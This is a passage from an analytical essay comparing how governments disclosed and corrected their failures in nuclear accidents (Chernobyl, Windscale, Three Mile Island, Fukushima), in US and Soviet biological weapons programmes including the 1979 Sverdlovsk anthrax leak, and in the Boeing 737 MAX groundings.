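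Moscow ordered the evacuation of Pripyat once it realised how serious the accident was, and buses took the residents away on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion. Rumours were already spreading in Kyiv when the evacuees arrived, but officials had not told the public what had happened, according to BB.lv's *Chernobyl Disaster* (2026).

News of the Chernobyl accident came out through Sweden. On the morning of 28 April, workers passing through the gates of the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, set off radiation alarms. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that the institute heard of it at about 10 a.m. and that its emergency task force met half an hour later. The plant seemed at first to be the source, and managers evacuated part of the site. Jensen and Lindhe write in *Monitoring the fallout* that it soon became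 clear that radiation was up along the whole eastern coast.

Moscow denied for six hours that anything was wrong, according to Time. At 9 p.m. on 28 April, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a television newsreader read a four-sentence statement. It disclosed that an accident had damaged one of Chernobyl's reactors and that a government commission was at work, but gave no figures or advice. UPI (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident. The Soviet government was still denying the military origin of a 1979 anthrax outbreak.

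On 1 May the authorities held the usual May Day parade in Kyiv, although fallout had contaminated the city (Euromaidan Press, 2021). KGB officers posing as passers-by kept foreign reporters from talking to local people. A week later the health ministry secretly raised the permitted radiation dose for the population to ten times the old limit, and up to fifty times in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament who copied the Politburo's secret minutes in 1991, noticed that hospitals began discharging large numbers of patients at about this time, and she believes the new limits explain the discharges. The minutes record 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment on 12 May, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. In August the leadership approved a plan to mix contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat and distribute it around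 the country.

### The clean-up and the refits

Once the leaders in Moscow understood the accident, they acted on a scale that few governments could have matched. They moved about 135,000 people out of a zone 30 kilometres around the plant, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), although BTA, the Bulgarian news agency, gives about 115,000. Helicopters dropped some 5,000 tonnes of lead, sand, clay and boron on the burning reactor. About 600,000 people worked on the clean-up between 1986 and 1990. In *Top Secret Chernobyl*, a second volume of declassified documents, Savranskaya (2020) concludes that the system was badly unprepared for the disaster but could quickly concentrate its resources on it.

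This effort is good evidence for the decisiveness claim, but it also relied on people who could not easily refuse. By the end of 1986 it included 22,500 servicemen. That October, a group of clean-up workers in a sanatorium wrote to *Pravda*, the party newspaper, complaining that they lacked warm clothes, proper check-ups and the housing officials had promised. The editor passed the letter to the Politburo instead of publishing it, and the Politburo ordered help and condemned the "heartless" treatment of the men.

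The government also moved quickly to change its reactors, announcing the main technical measures less than six weeks after the explosion. Engineers put extra neutron absorbers into the cores and raised the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30. Over the following years they fitted new control rods with no column of water beneath them, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate emergency system that worked in under 2.5 seconds. Shteynberg's commission concluded from the speed of these repairs that the designers had already known how to make the reactor safer before the accident.

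### Two verdicts on the operators

In late August 1986, a Soviet delegation of 28 specialists led by Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) described the presentation as "very frank", and it exceeded the foreign experts' expectations. This was a real change for a state that had denied everything four months earlier. The delegation admitted that steam sped up the reaction. But its report gave the prime cause as an "extremely improbable" series of rule violations by the staff, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, and omitted the fault in the control rods.

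Legasov's delegation gave foreign experts a more favourable account of the RBMK reactor than the Politburo had received. On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government's investigation, had told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design and called for an end to building them. He said the ministry, the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute shared the blame.

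The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, based its 1986 report on what the delegation told it. By 1992 it had corrected its account after reading Shteynberg's findings and a second Soviet study.

| Point | The panel in 1986 | The panel in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | Procedures forbade it | No such rule existed; the claim came from oral statements by Soviet experts |
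| Switching off the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the staff had; no effect on the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | It would have saved the reactor | It might have destroyed the reactor at that moment instead |
| Too low a margin of rods | A violation | A violation, but with dangers that nobody had explained to the operators |
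| Design of the control rods | Graphite fault not mentioned | Probably a decisive factor |

The panel shifted some of the blame to the reactor's design and to a system in which nobody independent had checked it. It still thought that the operators had acted with very poor judgement, above all when they changed the test plan on the spot after failing to reach the planned power. In 1986 the panel had also credited the RBMK's designers with learning from the American accident at Three Mile Island, but the IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to the 1992 report that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons.

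By then a Soviet court had already sent Dyatlov to prison. The mistaken verdict had also suited Western nuclear companies, which wanted to reassure their own public. A later article in Nuclear Engineering International describes how they endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Western scientists did more to correct the mistake. They could not make their calculations match the published power surge, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rod effect before Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

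Shteynberg's commission began work in 1990, when Soviet newspapers were much freer than in 1986 and the country had just held its first contested elections in decades. This timing supports the error-correction claim, because the government could repair its reactors within months under the old system but publicly explained why they needed repair only as that system was breaking down.

### Windscale, 1957

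Britain took far longer to publish an honest account of its worst reactor accident. The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for nuclear bombs. In October 1957 one of them caught fire during a routine procedure in which operators heated its graphite to release stored energy. The fire had probably been burning for about two days when they discovered it on 10 October. They put it out with water the next day.

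The immediate response was quite open. The press had the story within about a day, and officials began to ban local milk on 12 October, soon extending the ban to some 500 square kilometres. The government was less open about the causes. William Penney, who had led the British bomb project, finished an inquiry within three weeks of the fire. He criticised the operators' decisions but also found that the reactor had too few instruments and no proper manual for the procedure. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a summary, which put more of the blame on the staff. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again and feared that the full report would damage confidence in British competence. The full report became public in January 1988.

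The Soviet Union provides a close comparison. Less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals. The authorities evacuated nearby villages without telling the residents why, and acknowledged the explosion only in 1989. Both governments had military reasons to keep the causes secret, and did so for about three decades. But people in Cumberland knew within days that there had been a fire and that they should not drink the milk, whereas people near Kyshtym had no such information.

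At Windscale, too, the body that promoted nuclear energy also judged its own safety. This was the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the reactors and had Penney as a senior member. In 1959 Parliament created a licensing system with outside inspectors, but exempted the authority's own sites.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators turned down the emergency cooling because a misleading instrument seemed to show plenty of water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and someone closed off the leak after about twenty minutes, so no damage followed.

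Bert Dunn was an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed both plants' reactors. In February 1978 he warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he asked them to send operators clearer instructions. The request stalled in an internal discussion about possible side effects. On 28 March 1979 a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators, who had not heard about Davis-Besse, turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The thick containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

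Dunn's memo closely resembles the Soviet letters of 1983 and 1984. In each case engineers reported a fault in writing, but the organisation that received the warning did not pass it on to the control room in usable form. Neither a free press nor elections helped in Dunn's case, because the knowledge stayed inside a private company and no reporter knew to ask for it.

The aftermath was very different. News agencies reported the accident the same morning, although the plant's owners played it down and officials gave contradictory statements for days. On the third day the governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which took evidence in public and reported in October 1979. The public could read about Dunn's memo within seven months of the accident, but the history of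 the Soviet rods did not become public until 1991.

Kemeny's commission accepted that the operators had made serious mistakes, but it blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a control room that made the problem hard to see. It also strongly criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had begun work in January 1975 after a 1974 law split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The old agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Kemeny's group found that its promotional attitudes had survived the split.

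In December 1979 the electricity companies set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects members' plants and circulates reports of faults, a service that was missing after Davis-Besse. The companies had a strong motive to cooperate, since another accident anywhere could close all their plants. This part of the correction began with public exposure but has continued largely in private, because the institute keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential.

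### Fukushima, 2011

Japan had been a democracy for more than sixty years when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The waves were about 14 metres high, while the design estimate was less than 6 metres. They flooded the generators that ran the cooling pumps, and three cores melted.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The calculation relied on a government body's 2002 assessment of where large earthquakes might occur. TEPCO's managers doubted that assessment, asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further and built no new defences. They gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. The public learned of it that August.

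Like its Soviet counterpart, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The conflict of interest showed in 2000, when an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors told the regulator that the company had falsified safety records, and officials passed his name to TEPCO. The scandal became public in 2002, and TEPCO had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. The press reported the scandal and senior executives resigned, but the regulator remained part of the ministry.

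The government ordered people near the plant to leave on the evening of the tsunami. But for more than a week officials did not publish computer forecasts of where the fallout would go, and some people from the town of Namie fled into its path. TEPCO took two months to confirm that fuel had melted. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the first in the country's history. In July 2012 it called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. That September Japan opened a new regulator outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission had powers of inquiry that no outsider had in the Soviet Union in 1986. But it used them only after the disaster, although journalists and opposition politicians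 had been able to criticise the ties between the government, the regulator and TEPCO for decades.

### The four intervals

A reactor becomes dangerous when a fault enters its design, and again when its core fails. The table therefore shows how long before the accident insiders knew of the fault, if they did, and measures the other intervals from the accident.

| Accident | Insiders knew | Public told | Government acted | Rule or design revised |
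|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | About 2 days after the fire began | Of the fire: about a day after its discovery. Full report: 30 years | Milk ban 2 days after the discovery | About 2 years (outside licensing) |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 18 months before | Of the accident: same morning. Of the earlier warnings: 7 months | 2 days (advice to leave) | Within a year |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Steam effect: about 10 years before. Rods: over 2 years before | Of the accident: 68 hours. Full account of the faults: 5 years | 36 hours (Pripyat) | First measures in under 6 weeks |
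| Fukushima, 2011 | 3 years before | Of the accident: same day. Of the tsunami estimate: 5 months | Same evening | 18 months (new regulator) |

Democracies were clearly faster to tell people that an accident had happened. They were usually faster to disclose the cause too, but Britain was by far the slowest of the four countries, so democracies do not always expose their mistakes. The first column shows no such difference. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, TEPCO and the Soviet institutes all had the relevant warning well before the accident, but none of them got anyone to act on it.

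The Soviet government was the quickest to make changes. The theory of veto players would predict this, because the government owned every RBMK and needed nobody's consent to change them. The comparison overstates its speed, though, because its engineers had drawn up most of the changes years earlier. The column also mixes new hardware with new institutions, which take longer to build. The Soviet government also had the strongest reason to hurry, because Chernobyl released far more radiation than the other three accidents.

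### Can correction go too far?

A government can also overreact to a mistake, and elections may encourage this if voters fear a rare disaster more than a constant harm. Germany is the usual example. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Within a week of the 2011 tsunami in Japan, and shortly before an important state election, it reversed itself and ordered the oldest ones to shut down. That summer parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

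In 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshay Jha used hourly data on German power plants to model which ones would have produced less if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The same year, Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated that Germany and Japan could have avoided about 28,000 deaths by 2017 if they had cut coal and gas after 2011 instead of nuclear power.

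Whether the phase-out was a mistake depends on how many deaths it prevented. Savranskaya's collection cites a 2005 United Nations study that projected about 4,000 deaths among Chernobyl's clean-up workers and evacuees. If that figure is right, the closures saved lives overall only if they prevented a Chernobyl about every three and a half years (4,000 / 1,100 = 3.6). Greenpeace attributed 200,000 deaths to the accident, in which case preventing one every 180 years would be enough. Most estimates are much closer to the United Nations' figure, and German reactors had the strong containment that Chernobyl lacked. This is strong evidence against the policy, at least for the years in which coal replaced the reactors.

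One good reply is that Germans also objected to nuclear waste and to the chance of losing a region for generations, as Ukraine and Belarus did, and a count of deaths leaves these out. Another is that the baseline is open to dispute. Under a 2002 law, Germany had already planned to phase out nuclear power by about the early 2020s, so the 2011 decision partly restored an older policy that several elections had tested. Compared with that law, the 2011 closures caused fewer deaths than the figure of 1,100 a year suggests, because some of the reactors would have shut anyway.

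Even so, the pattern resembles the one Sen found in India. The victims of coal smoke die a few at a time in ordinary hospitals, and newspapers cannot identify them, while pictures of the explosions at Fukushima were widely broadcast. Japan shut its reactors after the accident, and by 2014 none was running. Electricity became more expensive, so people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting deaths from cold outnumbered those from the accident itself.

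Authoritarian governments handled the same problem differently. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to lose only four or five of the 35 reactors it had planned for 1986 to 1990, and thought public opposition would have little effect. China stopped approving new nuclear plants within a week of the tsunami, inspected the existing ones and resumed approvals in October 2012. This decision avoided extra deaths from coal pollution like those in Germany, but the government made it without a public debate in which residents near the planned plants could object.

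## Biological weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union

A state that runs a biological weapons programme creates the danger on purpose and keeps it secret, so reporters, judges and members of parliament do not know that there is anything to object to. Chernobyl, by contrast, was an accident at a plant that everyone in Pripyat knew about. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran biological weapons programmes during the Cold War. The United States gave up its weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and lied about a leak that killed at least 66 people. This history seems to favour democracy, although the American government also spent decades hiding tests it had carried out on its own citizens.

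### Nixon's renunciation

The American programme began during the Second World War. The Army opened a research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland in 1943, and the War Department published a short account of the work in January 1946. The programme then continued in secret for more than twenty years.

A chemical weapons accident drew attention to the American biological weapons program. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, after an aircraft sprayed a nerve agent. The Army at first denied responsibility, but within about a week Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon paper confirming the test. In February 1969 a television documentary prompted Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, to begin questioning the Pentagon about chemical and biological weapons. Congress then passed a law, effective 19 November 1969, that restricted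 open-air tests and required regular reports on spending.

The government had begun its own review that spring. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists a memo in which the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review, and another in which Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, urged President Richard Nixon to order one. Nixon made his decisions after the National Security Council met in November. He announced them on 25 November in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), saying that he had just discussed them with the leaders of Congress. The United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research.

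Public pressure probably explains the timing of the review, but it explains the result less well. The protests were mostly about nerve agents and the herbicides and tear gas American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon kept the chemical stockpile, promising only not to use lethal chemical weapons first, and gave up biological weapons, which few people had been protesting. *Biological warfare*, a review by the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, offers a strategic motive. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. Secret trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a large scale, but by renouncing them Nixon could suggest that they were not worth having. Tucker also thinks criticism over Vietnam was a likely factor, since a popular gesture on disarmament would help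 answer it.

Nixon's decision was an example of decisiveness in a democracy. The United States has many veto players in most areas of policy, but here Nixon could decide alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some offensive capacity, but he did not need their consent or that of Congress. He announced the decision about seven months after Laird's request, and the military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

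A president had decided alone to give up American biological weapons, and a later president could have reversed that decision alone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, made the policy harder to undo once the Senate approved the treaty in 1974. The convention also required each member to ban this work on its own territory. Britain passed a law in 1974 with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In the United States, a bill had been before Congress since 1970, but there was still no such law when the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson raised the matter at hearings recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977* (1977). Congress passed one in 1990, so it took twenty years to make it a crime for a citizen to build a biological weapon, compared with seven months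 for the government to give up its own.

### The Soviet programme after the treaty

At about the same time, Moscow did roughly the opposite of Washington, as Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. It signed the treaty in April 1972 and became one of the three governments that hold its official documents, while beginning a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

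Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. A government that had to defend its budget in parliament would have struggled to hide such a network. The Biological Weapons Convention did not help expose the network, because the treaty has no system of inspections.

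The Soviet programme may have been driven partly by a mistaken belief that the United States had never really stopped its own. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme, say Soviet officials held this belief and that it may have caused the massive expansion of work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Moscow could have learned otherwise from American newspapers and congressional records, but it had reason to doubt them because American intelligence ran a covert deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a hidden biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They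 do not claim to have settled why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons, but if they are right about the campaign, it undermined the United States' public renunciation of biological weapons.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The authorities responded quickly. By about 10 April a commission that included a Soviet deputy health minister was in charge, and the next day laboratory tests confirmed the disease. Medical teams visited patients' homes and gave antibiotics to their households, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible.

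But officials blamed tainted meat. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, guards burned it at checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and that those authorities might have saved more lives had they known. Nobody can say how many, because the antibiotics and vaccine were right for the disease whatever its source. New cases kept appearing for almost six weeks, so there was time to use the information if officials had shared it.

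*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that in October 1979 a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and that early in 1980 it gave details and an estimate of a thousand dead. American analysts re-examined satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk. Moscow called the accusation a lie meant to speed up the arms race.

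The CIA had asked Meselson to examine its evidence, much of it second-hand, and he was among the sceptics. He had good reason for caution, because the Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of attacking people in South-East Asia with a poison called "yellow rain", and he helped to show that it was bee droppings. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present the meat story in the United States and called it plausible. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

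Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk and got permission in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the official story and his own earlier view were wrong. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn on to compensate families, names on graves, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

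The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. The map placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

The researchers dated the release using five patients who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes there, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April and very rarely for the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases along the wind's path, so they concluded that the anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility that Monday.

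The study counted 66 deaths. It removed three people from the list of 68 because re-examination showed that they did not fit the diagnosis, and it added an unidentified man from the autopsy notes. The count may be slightly low because nobody interviewed residents inside Compound 19. Soviet doctors had reported 64 deaths in 1988, so the official toll was nearly right, although the official cause was false. The émigré press had correctly identified the cause but overstated the toll by a factor of fifteen. American intelligence had correctly concluded that there was a leak but thought that the later victims had eaten infected meat.

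### Defectors and a president

Newspapers contributed to the exposure only after censorship had weakened, when Soviet journalists started to question the meat story in 1990. By then Western governments knew much more than the Soviet public did, because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain in October 1989.

Hoffman (2010) published Kremlin papers on the Soviet biological weapons programme in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all earlier denials, and the ministry dropped the idea the next day. In May the British and American ambassadors protested, and the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account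 of the programme. Officials were thus misleading the leader who had promised openness after Chernobyl. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still telling the Americans that the country had no biological weapons.

Britain and the United States also kept the matter secret. They shared Pasechnik's information with each other and confronted Moscow in private, and President George Bush did not raise it at his summit with Gorbachev in December 1989. They had an understandable reason to avoid a public quarrel as the Cold War was ending, but their secrecy left their own citizens uninformed too.

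The admission came from Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first elected president, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He told Bush in February 1992 that the Americans had been right, and said publicly in May that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, he answered that nobody had asked him. His account of 1979 also illustrates a risk of decisive government. The head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had asked for the production plant to be scrapped, and Yeltsin believed that this had happened, but the military had moved the work to another region.

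The same year a second senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States and disclosed more about the programme. Russia later became less open about it. In 1998 a general in the defence ministry suggested that the most likely explanation for Sverdlovsk was sabotage meant to discredit the institute. By 2012 Russia was again officially denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme, and Russian law made it a crime to disclose information about it.

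### What the United States hid

In September 1950 a Navy ship sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in a mock attack. The Army considered the bacteria harmless and wanted to see how far they would spread. Reporters at Newsday exposed the test in late 1976, and in February 1977 the Army completed a review of its biological weapons programme to inform Congress and the public. The Army acknowledged 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, including some at an airport in Washington and in the New York subway.

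The harm from these tests is hard to establish. Edward Nevin, a patient in San Francisco, died of an infection with the same kind of bacteria soon after the 1950 test. His family learned of the test from the news 26 years later, sued the government and lost. At the 1977 hearings, several scientists told senators that no organism is safe to spray over a large and varied population, some of whom will be ill. Meselson thought the military had learned very little from the tests.

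More information became public a quarter of a century later. The U.S. Senate's *The Department of Defense's Inquiry into Project 112* (2003) records a hearing on a series of tests from the 1960s and early 1970s, some aboard Navy ships. Under pressure from veterans and journalists, the Pentagon had only recently acknowledged that some of the tests involved real chemical and biological agents.

The government's radiation experiments took even longer to reach the public in full. Federal agencies sponsored nearly 4,000 of them between 1944 and 1974, according to *The Human Radiation Experiments* (Faden, 1996), the report of a committee that President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994. Most used very low doses, but many subjects did not know they were part of an experiment, and in some cases they could not benefit from it. A 1953 memo signed by the defence secretary required consent for human experiments,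 but the memo itself was secret. The committee's most damaging finding, as summarised by the Los Angeles Times (1995), was that officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits rather than to protect national security. The government did not fully disclose about 250 deliberate releases of radiation near Pueblo Indian lands in New Mexico until 1994.

A free press was slow to bring about a correction here. A newsletter reported on the experiments in 1976, the magazine Mother Jones did so in 1981 and a House subcommittee in 1986, but little happened. In November 1993 the Albuquerque Tribune identified some of the patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, responded by opening her department's files, and Clinton appointed the committee a few weeks later. The Tribune's report had more effect because it named patients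 and told readers about their families, and because the Cold War was over and O'Leary had no stake in defending the past.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments published its findings in October 1995, and Clinton apologised. The committee recommended compensation for people whom the experiments had harmed and for those from whom officials had hidden their involvement to avoid blame. Three members refused to support an apology to subjects who had suffered no physical harm, partly because the records were too poor to show who deserved one. The *ACHRE Report* also called for special protections for people in secret research. These protections still did not exist in 1995, more than twenty years after the last of the experiments the report covered.

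### The intervals when the state is the source

The first interval is usually zero in a secret programme, because the state knows what it is doing. Of the cases here, only Sverdlovsk was an accident. The Soviet health minister reported an airborne release to the KGB on 5 June 1979, two months after the leak, according to a 1991 note by a government adviser that the Meselson Archive holds in machine translation. The military presumably knew sooner.

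| Case | Insiders knew | Public told | Government acted | Policy revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tests over cities, from 1950 | From the start | 26 years | 19 years (end of the offensive programme) | 19 years (law restricting open-air tests) |
| American radiation experiments, from 1944 | From the start | First reports: 32 years. Official account: 51 years | 50 years (committee) | 30 years (federal consent rules) |
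| Sverdlovsk leak, 1979 | Within 2 months | Of anthrax: weeks. Of the leak: 13 years | 8 days (commission), for the wrong cause | 13 years (Yeltsin's ban) |
| Soviet programme, from the 1972 treaty | From the start | 20 years | 20 years (Yeltsin's ban) | 20 years, with later denial |

On these figures, the American government kept its secrets longer than the Soviet one. But Soviet secrecy ended when it did because the state collapsed, and it might otherwise have continued to this day. The American disclosures came under the same constitution that had allowed the secrecy. Investigators got the documents, and later governments have not withdrawn the admissions. The Soviet program also did much greater harm, since its leak killed dozens of people within weeks.

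Meselson told the senators in 1977 that openness was "the best guarantee of all" against misuse of biology, and that he was not aware of anybody developing new organisms as weapons. The Soviet Union was doing so at the time, and American openness could not reveal it. Soviet weapons designers also appear to have benefited from that openness by using American documents that the government had declassified in the 1970s. Washington tried to reclassify many of them in 2001, decades too late. This is an argument for keeping the methods secret but not the programme, because citizens can judge whether a programme should exist, and whether it puts them at risk, without reading its technical reports.

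The United States did not entirely follow that principle even after renouncing the weapons. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret defensive projects, some of which, critics thought, came close to breaching the convention. Weeks later someone mailed anthrax to newsrooms and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

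## The Boeing 737 MAX and China Eastern flight 5735

A government can keep a weapons programme secret for decades, but an airliner crash usually becomes public within hours. The cause is easier to hide, because the evidence lies in flight recorders, company files and laboratories that outsiders can't access. In March 2019, after a fatal crash, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) was the first major regulator to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, about two and a half days before the United States did. Three years later a China Eastern Boeing jet crashed with 132 people on board, and the CAAC still has not told the public why.

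### Two crashes in five months

The MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If the sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

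Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in this way on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had certified the aircraft, issued an emergency order reminding pilots of an existing procedure for a runaway tail. Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days after that. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or one every two or three years. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157.

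### The order of the groundings

The next morning, China ordered 13 airlines to ground 96 jets, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Asia-based Airlines First to Ban Operations of Boeing 737 MAX 8*, and Indonesia followed the same day.

| March 2019 | Authorities that suspended MAX flights |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, the European Union, India |
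| 13 March | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Hong Kong, Canada, then the United States |

The CAAC's grounding shows decisiveness at its best, since the regulator acted on thin evidence and was right. But Indonesia, a democracy that had lost 189 people in the first crash, grounded the aircraft only hours after China, and most large democracies did so a day after China. Fortune (2019) described Britain and Australia as breaking with convention by acting against the FAA's judgement. Aviation Today (2019) reported that the United States was the only place where the aircraft was still flying when President Donald Trump announced the American grounding.

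The United States, which had built and certified the aircraft, was the slowest to act. A day before the grounding order, the FAA's acting head said he had no basis for one. *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) recounts that he then cited new evidence from the wreckage linking the two crashes. Waiting for data is a defensible rule because it protects airlines from groundings based on rumour, but the FAA already had its own estimate of further crashes, which other regulators had not seen.

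A home regulator can act quickly, as the FAA did in January 2013 when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures in which nobody died. In 2019 it had a further reason to hesitate, because grounding the MAX meant admitting that it had been wrong to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. China had also certified the MAX, but it had relied heavily on the FAA's work and could blame the Americans.

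Beijing may also have had a commercial motive for grounding the plane. In March 2019, China and the United States were negotiating an end to a tariff war, Boeing was one of America's largest exporters, and a Chinese state company was developing a rival to the 737. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* presented the order as a challenge to the FAA's authority over world aviation. But a safety motive fits at least as well, since countries without a trade dispute also grounded the plane within two days and the order forced Chinese airlines to cancel flights.

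Politics better explains what came later. American airlines resumed MAX flights in December 2020 and European ones early in 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. During another tariff war in April 2025, Beijing reportedly told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing jets, then relented when the two sides reached a truce. Chinese leaders evidently use Boeing orders as leverage, which makes a mixed motive in 2019 plausible, though nobody has shown that there was one.

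### The American inquiry

The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated the MAX for 18 months. It collected about 600,000 pages of records, held public hearings and published its final report in September 2020. The public learned of the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes at one of those hearings, in December 2019.

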